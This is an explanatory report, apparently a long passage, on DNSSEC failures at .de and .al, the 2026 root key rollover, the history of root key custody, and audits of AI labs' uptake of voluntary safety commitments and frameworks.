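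### Three different keys with the same identifiers

DENIC keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without releasing the private key. On 5 May it was replacing its zone-signing key. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a program that the registry had written itself:

1. The program should have generated one key pair and loaded it into all three modules. Instead it generated a different pair for each module.
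2. All three pairs had the same identifiers, including the key tag 33834. A key tag is a short number in each signature that tells a resolver which public key to use.
3. The next step in the process assumed that the three pairs were identical, and published only one of the three public keys in the .de zone.
4. All three modules then signed records. Only one of them held the private key that matched the published key, so resolvers could verify only about a third of the signatures.

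For the other two thirds, a resolver found a key with the right tag, but the signature failed the check, so the resolver had to treat the answer as bogus. Two unrelated keys can share a tag by chance, which engineers call a collision. An addendum of 11 May to DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026) ruled out a collision in this case.

The failure also affected unsigned domains because the parent zone has to prove that they have no DS record. In .de, that proof is an NSEC3 record, which is signed with the zone-signing key like any other. When that signature was invalid, the resolver had to reject the answer for the unsigned domain too.

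Leaving a German domain unsigned therefore would not have protected it from this outage, which weakens one common argument against signing. Signing adds the risk of mistakes by the domain's own DNS operator, but the risk of a mistake by the registry exists either way. Only users whose resolvers did not validate DNSSEC signatures were unaffected.

### Why nobody stopped it in time

DENIC had introduced this signing system, its third since 2011, only a month earlier. It had tested the system and commissioned an external audit. But its test environment contained only one hardware module. With one module, making a key for each module gives the same result as making one key for all of them, so the fault could not appear. A trial run alongside the old system did not reveal it either.

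DENIC also had no check that could block a faulty zone before publication. The .de zone is so large that the registry updates it piece by piece and never has a complete file of each version to inspect. Three monitoring tools that continuously check the live zone detected the invalid signatures, but DENIC said the resulting notifications "were not processed correctly". It did not say whether the alerts went to the wrong place or someone misread them.

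That gap matters, because the bug explains how the outage began but only the missed alerts explain why it lasted so long. A critique on the blog miek.nl (2026) welcomed DENIC's openness but complained that the report had no timeline and few technical details, and that half of its planned measures were vague. The times in DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026) and in the account by Cloudflare's engineers make it possible to put together a rough timeline:

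| Time on 5 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 19:30 | Cloudflare's resolver begins to receive invalid signatures |
| 19:57 | The outage begins, according to DENIC |
| 22:08 | DENIC begins to distribute a correct zone |
| 22:17 | Cloudflare suspends validation for .de |
| 23:15 | DENIC has fully restored normal service |

DENIC's starting time is almost half an hour later than Cloudflare's, and neither company explains the difference. DENIC may have counted from when it saw an effect on users, which would lag behind the first bad signatures because resolvers still had older answers cached.

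DENIC has since promised more alerts, a faster way to switch to a valid backup, a partial check of the zone before publication and a more realistic test environment. It has also suspended changes of the zone-signing key until it improves its software development and testing. The suspension prevents a repeat but keeps the same key in service for longer. Many large Dutch and Swedish operators had likewise left their keys in place for years.

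### Switching validation off for a whole country

Cloudflare's resolver reduced the outage's effects before anyone intervened. When it cannot get a valid new answer, it may keep using an expired one from its cache. Neuteboom and colleagues report that the rate of successful answers for .de therefore stayed fairly stable, when it would otherwise have fallen steadily from 19:30. The count of failed queries rose sharply, but this exaggerates the harm because a device often repeats a failed query three or more times.

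Old answers could not help with sites that nobody had looked up recently. The standard tool for those is a negative trust anchor, which makes a resolver treat one zone as unsigned. Cloudflare had no such feature, so it used a general override to get the same effect. Quad9's *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026) announced that Quad9 had also used negative trust anchors for .de and had removed them once the fault seemed to be over.

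Neuteboom and colleagues considered the temporary loss of protection against forgery acceptable because the failure was widespread, public and the same for every validating resolver. Their reasoning is sound for this kind of fault, because an attacker who forges answers on one network cannot easily make a top-level domain fail everywhere at once. A worldwide failure is much more likely to be the registry's mistake. The reasoning is weaker if someone has broken into the registry, since that would also affect everyone. DENIC found no sign of a break-in, but its full investigation came later.

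Neuteboom and colleagues also write that resolver operators across the internet suspended validation within an hour. Cloudflare took about two hours and 47 minutes from the first invalid signatures to do so, and by then DENIC had been distributing a correct zone for nine minutes. This evidence suggests that suspending validation, though useful, is not a fast remedy.

### Albania loses its signatures

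Two months later a simpler mistake disabled .al, the domain of Albania's government services, banks and media. According to Cloudflare (2026), Albania's communications authority replaced the zone's key on 3 July before the root had a DS record for the new one:

1. At about 14:15 UTC it published a new key and removed the old one. The root still held the fingerprint of the old key, so validation failed for all of .al.
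2. At about 17:00 it removed the new key without restoring the old one. The zone now had no keys at all, and the fingerprint in the root still told resolvers to expect one.
3. At about 19:15 it had the DS record removed from the root. Resolvers then treated .al as unsigned, and its sites became reachable again.

Cloudflare had tried to contact the authority before suspending validation at 17:15. It got no reply, partly because the authority's contact addresses were under .al and had stopped working.

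The German and Albanian failures both began with a planned key change but otherwise had little in common technically. DENIC had an audited system and three monitoring tools, but there was a fault deep in its own software, whereas the Albanian operator carried out the steps of the key change in the wrong order. Abandoning DNSSEC is the quickest repair for an operator in trouble, and .al was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account later in July, which left every domain under it without DNSSEC.

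As a result of the incident, Cloudflare's resolver now attaches a code, number 33, to every answer it gives under a negative trust anchor. Previously, such answers looked exactly like ones that a resolver had checked. An application can read the code and decide, for example, not to send a password. This works only if applications check for the code, and other resolvers have yet to adopt it widely.

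### The root key change of October 2026

A faulty key change at the root could affect every validating resolver. Each resolver has its own copy of the root key, so all of them must get the new key before the old one is retired. Engineers had changed the root key only once before, on 11 October 2018, with a few disruptions that Verisign thinks better preparation could have prevented. The plan had been to change the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies at which officials use the root key, and a later move to new hardware modules required generating another key, KSK-2024.

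ICANN published this key, KSK-2024, in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over. A resolver with automatic updates accepts a new root key only after it has seen the key for 30 days, which makes it harder for an attacker to introduce a false one. According to ICANN, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had accepted KSK-2024 in July 2026. That figure excluded resolvers that do not report, and two days before the change Huston was still investigating what they would do. His test of users had found the new key in only a small minority of cases.

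At 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, ICANN began signing the root with KSK-2024. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reported no indication of widespread disruption. Huston's test must therefore have missed most of the resolvers that were ready, because otherwise validation would have failed for most users who depend on it. A few systems did fail, and on 15 October ICANN announced that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

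Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, gives two examples from user forums. An administrator reported that mail servers running version 22.04 or older of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, and that email had stopped moving. The owner of an Asus router found that its software contained only the old key. Both reports concern small machines that their owners rarely update, and news of a fault in such machines may take weeks to reach anyone who collects statistics.

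Huston estimated, according to the webcasting service ISOC LIVE, that about 60 million people used resolvers that had signalled that they did not trust the new key. That is roughly 3% of the two billion or so people whose resolvers validate. The worldwide validation rate nevertheless held steady, although it rose in India and a Bulgarian provider stopped validating. Some of the 60 million probably had a second resolver that did not validate, and some resolvers may have received the key just in time. Gains in a country as large as India could also offset many local losses in the worldwide rate.

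The change shows that operators can replace even the most sensitive key in DNSSEC without serious harm if the old and new keys overlap for long enough. Albania's operator allowed no overlap. But the root had 21 months of preparation, guides and videos from ICANN, and the attention of the whole industry, and an ordinary domain owner cannot count on any of these. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, generate a key of a more modern type later that year, and retire the present type in 2029.

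### Whether the protection justifies the risk

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, wrote the best-known case against DNSSEC, *Against DNSSEC* (2015). He argued that well-designed security protocols already allow for false DNS answers, as HTTPS does by requiring a certificate. In his view, DNSSEC would add expense and new ways to fail while protecting people from a threat that HTTPS had mostly removed. Huston, who has measured DNSSEC for more than a decade, argued similarly in *Calling Time on DNSSEC* (2024) that HTTPS covered most of the threat and that DNSSEC's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

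An attack in April 2018 gives some support to both sides. Attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers and supplied false addresses for MyEtherWallet, a website where people managed cryptocurrency. Browsers warned visitors that the certificate was invalid, consistent with Ptacek's argument, but some people clicked through the warning and lost their money. If the domain had been signed, a validating resolver would have rejected the false address, and its users would never have reached the warning. But the attackers would presumably have stolen far more without the certificate warning.

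The engineer Edward Lewis blames the design of DNSSEC as well as the economics. Discounts and better registrars can change the economics, but they would not have prevented the Albanian failure. DNSSEC requires two organisations to update matching records in the right order, and a mismatch makes the whole zone unreachable, not just less secure. Automation can carry out the steps in order, though the .de failure began in a program that DENIC had written to automate them.

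Defenders include Roy Arends, a co-author of the 2005 standard, and SIDN, the Dutch registry. They argue, among other things, that the lists of DNSSEC outages that critics cite lack context, because they seldom show how many people an outage affected or how often the DNS fails for other reasons. For example, in May 2010, a year before .de adopted DNSSEC, DENIC distributed an incomplete copy of the .de zone, and for part of an afternoon most of its servers replied that many existing domains did not exist. That mistake affected everyone, whereas the one in 2026 spared people whose resolvers did not validate. Neuteboom and colleagues also point out that a top-level domain goes down if its servers become unreachable, whether or not it is signed.

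Defenders also answer that the tools have improved, which is true of the standard software. DENIC found no malfunction in Knot, the widely used program it runs alongside its own software. The fault was in the part DENIC had added. Better tools reduce the risk most for operators who use them unmodified, which is more practical for a small domain than for a registry with several hardware modules at two sites.

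No collection of incident reports can settle whether the benefits exceed the costs, because outages leave a public record and prevented attacks usually do not. When a resolver rejects a forged answer, the user sees only the usual error, and nobody writes a report about it. Small failures are missing as well. Hardly any of the domains that failed validation in the 2025 scan would have received the attention that .de did. CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data* argues that single checks overlook faults that keep returning, and proposes a long-term record of signed domains. Such a record would give a much better estimate of the risk of failure, but still none of the number of attacks prevented. (AI labs have the same difficulty when they delay a model after a worrying test, since nobody can observe the harm that would have followed.)

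A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Let v be the share of a site's users whose resolvers validate. Let F be the yearly loss that the owner should expect from forged answers if no resolver validated, and E the yearly loss from the operator's own DNSSEC errors if every resolver did. If c is the yearly cost of running DNSSEC, the owner's net benefit from signing is

v × (F − E) − c

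Both F and E are multiplied by v, because a resolver stops forgeries and rejects faulty signatures only if it validates. For illustration, suppose that a successful forgery would cost a company €1 million, and that an operator's error would cost it €100,000 and happens once in ten years. E is then €10,000 a year.

| How often a forgery would succeed | F, per year | Net benefit before c, if 36% validate | Net benefit before c, if everyone validates |
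|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | €20,000 | €3,600 | €10,000 |
| Once in 200 years | €5,000 | −€1,800 | −€5,000 |

Ozment and Schechter's model assumes that more validation makes signing more attractive, which is true if forgeries are common enough. If forgeries are rare, more validation makes signing less attractive, because an error then cuts off more visitors, and there would be no tipping point to reach. This would help explain why the owners of the busiest names have not signed even though a third of users now validate. HTTPS already makes F small for them, and the high cost of an outage makes E large. But nobody has measured F, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

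The size of E depends on skill. In the eco association's survey, far more respondents blamed a lack of expertise than saw no need for DNSSEC. That better fits the critics' complaint that DNSSEC is too hard to run safely than their view that it is unnecessary. But companies that dismissed DNSSEC years ago were probably less likely to take part in the survey.

### How certificates depend on the DNS

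The defenders' best answer to Ptacek is that HTTPS relies on the DNS. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate for example.com, it must check that the applicant controls the domain. It usually asks the applicant to place a particular file on the website or record in the domain's DNS zone, then looks up the domain to check for it. An attacker who can forge the DNS answers that reach the certificate authority can pass this test and receive a genuine certificate. Visitors to an imitation site using that certificate would see no warning.

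On 15 March 2026, a rule of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common requirements, began to address this. Certificate authorities must now validate DNSSEC when they check who controls a domain and when they read its CAA records, in which the owner can name the only authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. The rule does not require anyone to sign a domain. An unsigned domain can still get a certificate as before, but its owner does not gain the protection.

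The rule changes the owner's calculation because this benefit is not multiplied by v. The certificate authority does the checking, so a signed domain is better protected against fraudulent certificates even if none of its visitors has a validating resolver. The owner can benefit without waiting for internet providers to turn on validation, much as a site could benefit from HTTPS when few others had adopted it.

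The size of the benefit is uncertain. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, validated DNSSEC before the rule, so many signed domains already had this protection. Certificate authorities must also repeat their checks from several distant points on the internet, which makes it much harder to deceive them with forged answers on one network. These checks protect unsigned domains too, which reduces what an owner gains by signing.

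The rule also makes a DNSSEC failure slightly more disruptive. Certificate authorities are not allowed to suspend validation for these checks the way Cloudflare did for its users. During an outage like the one in .de, the owner of an affected domain could not get a new certificate until the registry repaired its signatures. A delay of three hours would rarely matter, because most sites renew their certificates automatically days or weeks before they expire.

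## Who should hold the root key: the record of the custody dispute

ICANN replaced the root key in October 2026 with little argument about its right to do so. Before the root had a key, governments, companies and engineers disagreed for years about who should hold it.

In the mid-2000s, three organisations handled every change to the root zone. ICANN checked the request from the top-level domain's operator, the US Commerce Department authorised it, and Verisign edited the zone and sent it to the root servers. The department could therefore block a change to another country's entry, and some governments resented this.

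DNSSEC looked likely to entrench US control of the root. Anyone who disliked the official root could in principle point a resolver at a rival one. But once resolvers relied on a root key, the operator of a rival root would have to strip out the official signatures, add new ones and persuade resolver operators to install a different key. Paul Vixie of ISC told a panel in Washington in May 2007 that whoever had the key could decide who edited the root zone and who ran its servers. The holder would have "the keys to the Internet kingdom", he said, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that criticised that control.

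### The "master key" story

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for much of the work on DNSSEC, although the Commerce Department had authority over the root. In August 2006 the consulting firm DNK gave Homeland Security a report on obstacles to adoption. The report listed "ownership of DNSSEC keys and registration" and trust in the US government's intentions as possible obstacles for several groups. The Internet Governance Project publicised the report as proof that officials knew root signing was political. Thierry Moreau, a consultant who had sat on the Washington panel, replied that political barriers took up only a very small part of the report.

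The warning soon proved accurate. In autumn 2006 Homeland Security circulated a draft plan for signing the root. The Internet Governance Project says the draft went to a small group of traditional US allies, while a news agency reported that it went to a long list of international experts. At ICANN's Lisbon meeting in March 2007, Bernard Turcotte, the head of Canada's registry, said that managers of country domains were worried about the plan.

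On 30 March 2007 the German news site heise reported that the US Department of Homeland Security wanted the root key "solidly in the hands of the US government". *U.S. Department of Homeland Security wants master key for root DNS* (Williams, 2007) reproduced the article on an ICANN mailing list, where another participant predicted that governments would respond by setting up their own roots. *Should DHS get the keys to the kingdom?*, a column in the American trade publication Route Fifty, repeated the claim but expressed doubt that the key would add much to the control Washington already had through ICANN.

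People close to the project said the reports were wrong. Douglas Maughan, who managed it at Homeland Security, told United Press International that the draft did not propose anyone as key holder and mentioned the department only on its cover, because the department had paid for the draft. He called the idea that a key holder would forge addresses "just silly". A contributor to a network operators' mailing list, who signed as Marc and had helped write the White House's 2003 cybersecurity strategy, complained that the reporter had got all the facts wrong.

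The agency's article, republished by Government Technology as *Owning the Keys That Will Make the Internet More Secure*, explains that the draft's options for holding the key came down to a government agency or a contractor. Government custody was therefore an option, though Heise had reported it as a demand. Maughan also promised new wording to make clear that a non-governmental body or another country's agency could hold the key, which suggests that the first draft had left this unclear.

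### ICANN's plan and Verisign's plan

The Internet Governance Project wanted several organisations of equal standing to sign the root, each with its own key. Its *Securing the Root* (2007) argued that if one failed, resolvers could rely on the others. Verisign's representative on the Washington panel, Matt Larson, objected that the root zone changed twice a day and that extra signers would make the process less reliable.

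The Kaminsky attack in 2008 made the question urgent. On 2 September Twomey (2008), ICANN's chief executive, sent the Commerce Department a plan that outside experts had reviewed. ICANN would edit the root zone, hold both its keys and sign it. The department would still authorise changes, and Verisign would only distribute the signed zone. But NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, had already written in July that it had no plans to transfer management of the root zone file to ICANN, in a letter published as *Improving Institutional Confidence in ICANN*.

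Verisign replied three weeks later with a plan that preserved everyone's existing role. In Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008), the company would go on editing the zone and would also sign it with the zone-signing key. The twelve organisations that ran the root servers would share control of the root key:

1. Each organisation would send a representative to Verisign's secure site in California, and receive a plastic key and choose a PIN for it.
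2. The representatives would create the root key inside a tamper-resistant device. The device would work only when enough of them had inserted their plastic keys and entered their PINs.
3. The number required would be one fewer than half of those taking part, so five of twelve.
4. They would meet once a year to approve twelve sets of keys, one for each month. Verisign would store the device between meetings.

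ICANN and Verisign each had a technical argument for doing the signing itself. If ICANN signed the data where it checked it, the data would be protected before it went to anyone else. Verisign edited the zone, so signing there would avoid sending the file away and back, with a chance of corruption or delay at each step.

Verisign offered its plan as an answer to international concern, but only three of the twelve organisations were based outside the United States. Five American organisations could have used the key without the agreement of the three foreign ones. The Internet Governance Project estimated that the US government had substantial influence over the operators of six of the thirteen root servers, including the two that Verisign ran. It wanted the threshold for using the key to be above six and preferably above ten. A reader replied that the operators, which included universities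 and non-profits, had served the root well and were diverse enough.

### The consultation and the settlement

In October 2008, NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* asked the public to compare six ways of signing the root, including versions of both plans and a shared key. NTIA also insisted that key management be settled before anyone signed the real root. Twomey had told NTIA that ICANN would have to consult its community. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Commerce Department asks the world to comment on its plans*, NTIA stopped ICANN from holding that consultation, which left foreign governments to send their views to a US agency.

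Just over 35 comments had arrived by the deadline. The Internet Governance Project's *IGP files comments with NTIA on DNSSEC at the root* (2008) gave its first impression that commenters generally agreed signing the root would help, though many warned against haste. Some wanted a shared key so that no single body had ultimate authority. In *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root*, Hoffman (2008) and six other specialists wrote that either ICANN's root office or the server operators would be an acceptable signer, provided that someone started soon. They wanted a prompt start because top-level domains were beginning to publish separate keys, and every resolver that installed them would make the later move to a single root key riskier. They objected to a government or United Nations agency as signer because many internet providers would not trust it.

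Vixie had changed his emphasis too. In May 2007 he had focused on the power of the key holder. *Feds Start Moving on Net Security Hole* (Singel, 2008) reported that by October 2008 he thought the root had to be signed and "it does not matter by whom".

The settlement gave Verisign the zone-signing key and ICANN the root key. Dengate Thrush (2009), who chaired ICANN's board, wrote to NTIA on 28 May 2009 that ICANN understood the Commerce Department had already chosen Verisign to run the zone-signing key. He asked that ICANN manage the root key, arguing that this arrangement was the most likely to win support. ICANN (2009) announced the division on 3 June. Both ICANN and NTIA, in *Commerce Department to Work with ICANN and VeriSign* (2009), called it interim.

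The US government still had final authority. ICANN ran the root key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to a practice statement quoted in the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). ICANN and Verisign also needed NTIA's permission for the final stage of signing. A critic writing in CircleID's *DNSSEC root signature almost there* complained that the US government had arranged the discussion so that its influence would prevail, but doubted that a more open process would have produced a serious alternative.

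### The ceremonies and what they prevent

ICANN's staff cannot use the root key by themselves. Several times a year they meet outside volunteers, called crypto officers, at a secure site on the east or west coast of the United States. Each officer brings the key to a safe-deposit box that contains credentials for the signing device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to activate the device. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists a meeting planned for 12 August 2026 to sign the zone-signing keys for October to December. If that meeting had been cancelled, ICANN would have had seven weeks to arrange another before October.

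The safeguards deal with different dangers:

- *Two key holders.* Verisign uses the zone-signing key constantly, so that key is more exposed. If someone stole it, ICANN could endorse a replacement and resolvers would accept it without a new built-in key.
- *Signing devices that do not release the key.* An employee cannot copy the root key and use it elsewhere.
- *Outside officers.* ICANN cannot follow the normal procedure alone, even under pressure from a government. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign, so no single employer can supply all three.
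- *Two sites.* A fire or earthquake at one does not destroy the only copy.
- *Recovery volunteers.* Seven other people hold parts of a code that unlocks the encrypted backups. Five of them would have to meet if every signing device were lost.
- *Published scripts, logs and outside audits.* Outsiders can check what happened at each ceremony, and the officers report back on what they saw.

In 2010 newspapers reported that seven people held the keys to restart the internet. Schneier (2010) repeated the claim in *DNSSEC Root Key Split Among Seven People*, and readers corrected it in the comments. The seven were the recovery volunteers, who cannot rebuild the root key by themselves because they do not hold the backups.

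A rule that requires M of N people can withstand M − 1 dishonest members and N − M absences. Raising M improves the first number at the expense of the second:

| Arrangement | People or organisations needed | Dishonest members it withstands | Absences it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisign's 2008 plan | 5 of 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Internet Governance Project's preference | 11 of 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Routine use of the root key | 3 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
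| Recovery after loss of all devices | 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 |

The low threshold for routine use is less risky than it looks, because three dishonest officers would still have to get into a guarded site. However, one of Schneier's readers pointed out that staff could drill open the safes in an emergency, and that the safes were there more to reveal a break-in than to stop a determined one. An American authority that seized a site could presumably drill them open too, but it would have trouble keeping the seizure secret.

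### The end of US oversight

The Commerce Department's contract with ICANN for running the root expired on 1 October 2016, and the department gave up its power to approve changes to the root zone. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), an ICANN affiliate called PTI checks each request under a contract from ICANN, and the root zone maintainer, still Verisign, then carries it out. The 2025 edition has the same wording. The division of the keys that everyone called interim in 2009 has outlasted the government role it was designed around. But the signing sites remain in the United States, and ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American law.

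### Who holds an ordinary domain's key

Whoever runs an ordinary domain's servers usually holds its key. There is no public ceremony for that key, and many owners probably don't know who has it. When OVH signs a customer's domain by default, it creates and keeps the private key, and Cloudflare does the same for its customers. Owners who want to keep the key themselves have to do their own signing and find a registrar that accepts their DS record.

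The key gives a company that runs a domain's servers little new power while the customer stays. The company could use the key to sign a false address for the domain, but it could publish a false address before DNSSEC existed. The key matters more when the customer wants to leave, because a safe transfer needs the old company's help.

Domain owners who hold their own keys can sign their records on their own computers and give a hosting company only the signed copies, which it cannot alter without detection. They still depend on the registrar, which can replace the DS record with one containing the fingerprint of a different key.

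People feared that one body would have too much control over the root key. Among ordinary domains, uptake has been highest where owners let their registrar manage the keys, as at OVH and Google Domains. If every owner had to manage a private key, owners would be more independent, but far fewer domains would be signed.

### How much the dispute explains

The dispute probably delayed the signing of the root. By September 2008 Verisign had been signing a test copy for several months, and ICANN had been running its own test for even longer. NTIA insisted on settling key management first, which shows that custody was holding up the signing of the actual root. Larson had said in 2007 that Verisign was reluctant to sign .com before the root, so the delay also held up .com.

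Speakers on the 2007 panel also mentioned obstacles other than custody: DNSSEC was difficult to run, a root signer would take on liability, and registries had no way to charge for DNSSEC. Engineers also still had to find out whether a signed root would break anything, because Verisign's test copy did not answer queries from ordinary resolvers. About 31 months passed between the draft of autumn 2006 and the settlement, and another 13 before the root was signed. Even if everyone spent the first period waiting for a decision on custody, the dispute delayed signing by at most about two and a half years.

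The custody dispute is a much weaker explanation for what happened after 2010. NTIA announced the signed root in *Commerce Department, ICANN and VeriSign Deploy New Technology* (2010) and gave wider deployment lower in the DNS hierarchy as a main goal. Yet under the same root key, the share of signed domains reached 62% in .nl and stayed below 5% in .com. The dispute was common to both, so it cannot explain the difference. It could have lowered both rates, but evidently not enough to keep most .nl domains from being signed.

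The Dutch and Swedish registries knew about the dispute, since NTIA's *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC* lists both among those who answered the 2008 consultation. They still went on to run two of the most heavily signed domains in the world. This suggests that distrust of the United States was not decisive, because it should have held back registries in other countries most. Distrust may have mattered more to some of the countries whose top-level domains were still unsigned in 2021, but a lack of staff or money could explain those cases equally well.

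The end of US oversight in 2016 offers another test. Most of the growth in .com signing came after the start of 2020, and Google Domains' policy of signing by default explains it better than the end of oversight more than three years earlier. The test is imperfect because the key stayed in the United States. Still, when a registrar's administrator gave Chung and colleagues reasons for low uptake, none involved the root.

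If the dispute had been settled sooner, the industry might have had a signed root to turn to during the 2008 alarm over the Kaminsky vulnerability, before the patch made DNSSEC seem less urgent. The delay may therefore have had a lasting effect on adoption. Even with a signed root, domain owners would have needed registrars willing to pass on their DS records.

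## What audits find about labs' uptake of voluntary safety standards

Anyone can look up whether a domain has a DS record. Few of an AI lab's safety practices can be checked so directly, so researchers who measure uptake rely mostly on what labs publish. The uptake they find depends on which of four steps they count: signing a commitment, publishing a policy for keeping it, carrying out the policy, and letting an outsider check. Many labs have stopped partway, just as many domains are signed but have no DS record.

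### Who signed

The White House secured the first major set of commitments in 2023, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024.

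The signatories made eight promises. They would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, develop marks for AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they would study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

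The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Every company that signed in Seoul agreed to publish one, so outsiders could check whether each had done so.

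All the White House signatories were North American or British, while the Seoul group also included companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, did not sign.

### What the White House signatories could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, each in the commitments' own words, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored each company on each test, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

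On average, companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect, and others may not want to reveal their defences to potential thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to pass two of the three tests, so the need for secrecy does not justify every zero score.

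The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI output, but it is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues generally let them pass by default. The average among the other half was still 84%. All 16 companies also passed a test for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, but the researchers could not tell whether its members used it to share information about risks.

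The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the two months between them can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores reflect which companies were willing to sign early more than any effect of signing. Testing for that effect would require scores from before 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

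The White House also set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their word, whereas SIDN tested the domains it rewarded.

### Who published a safety framework

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

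The 60% of these 20 companies that published a framework is far above the share of domain owners who adopt DNSSEC. But the comparison overstates the labs' voluntary uptake, because all 20 had already promised to publish and a framework can commit a lab to very little.

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve policies. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine gave conditions for halting a release. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and the four that did not were those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

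In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same twelve companies' frameworks much more strictly. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

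Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so the low marks are not simply the result of impossible standards. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

The two studies differ most clearly on accountability. METR found it in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so the lab can decide later whether a model fits the description.

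### From paper to practice

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings that range from safety tests to military contracts. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C, Meta received D+, Z.ai and Alibaba received D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received F.

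| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Implementation, as the index reports it | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Substantially complete | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | In progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | In progress | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Substantially complete | C− |
| xAI | Signed | Published | In progress | D |
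| Z.ai | Signed | None | – | D− |
| Alibaba | Not signed | None | – | D− |
| Mistral | Signed | None | – | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | – | F |

The implementation column is the weakest evidence in the table, because much of it comes from the labs' own answers to a questionnaire. A lab marked "in progress" may be more candid than the others rather than slower. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

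The index is also biased, because two of its ten headings on information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. This bias probably does not account for the top three labs' lead, since the experts could give these headings as little weight as they liked and the same labs also did well in Wang and colleagues' study.

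An audit of documents can score a lab too low if its staff are careful but its policy is short, and too high if it ignores a detailed policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out.

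A safety commitment may do little good even if a lab keeps it. A lab can set a threshold so high that no model crosses it until it is too late, or hire an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues' method would give full credit in both cases.

### Who checks

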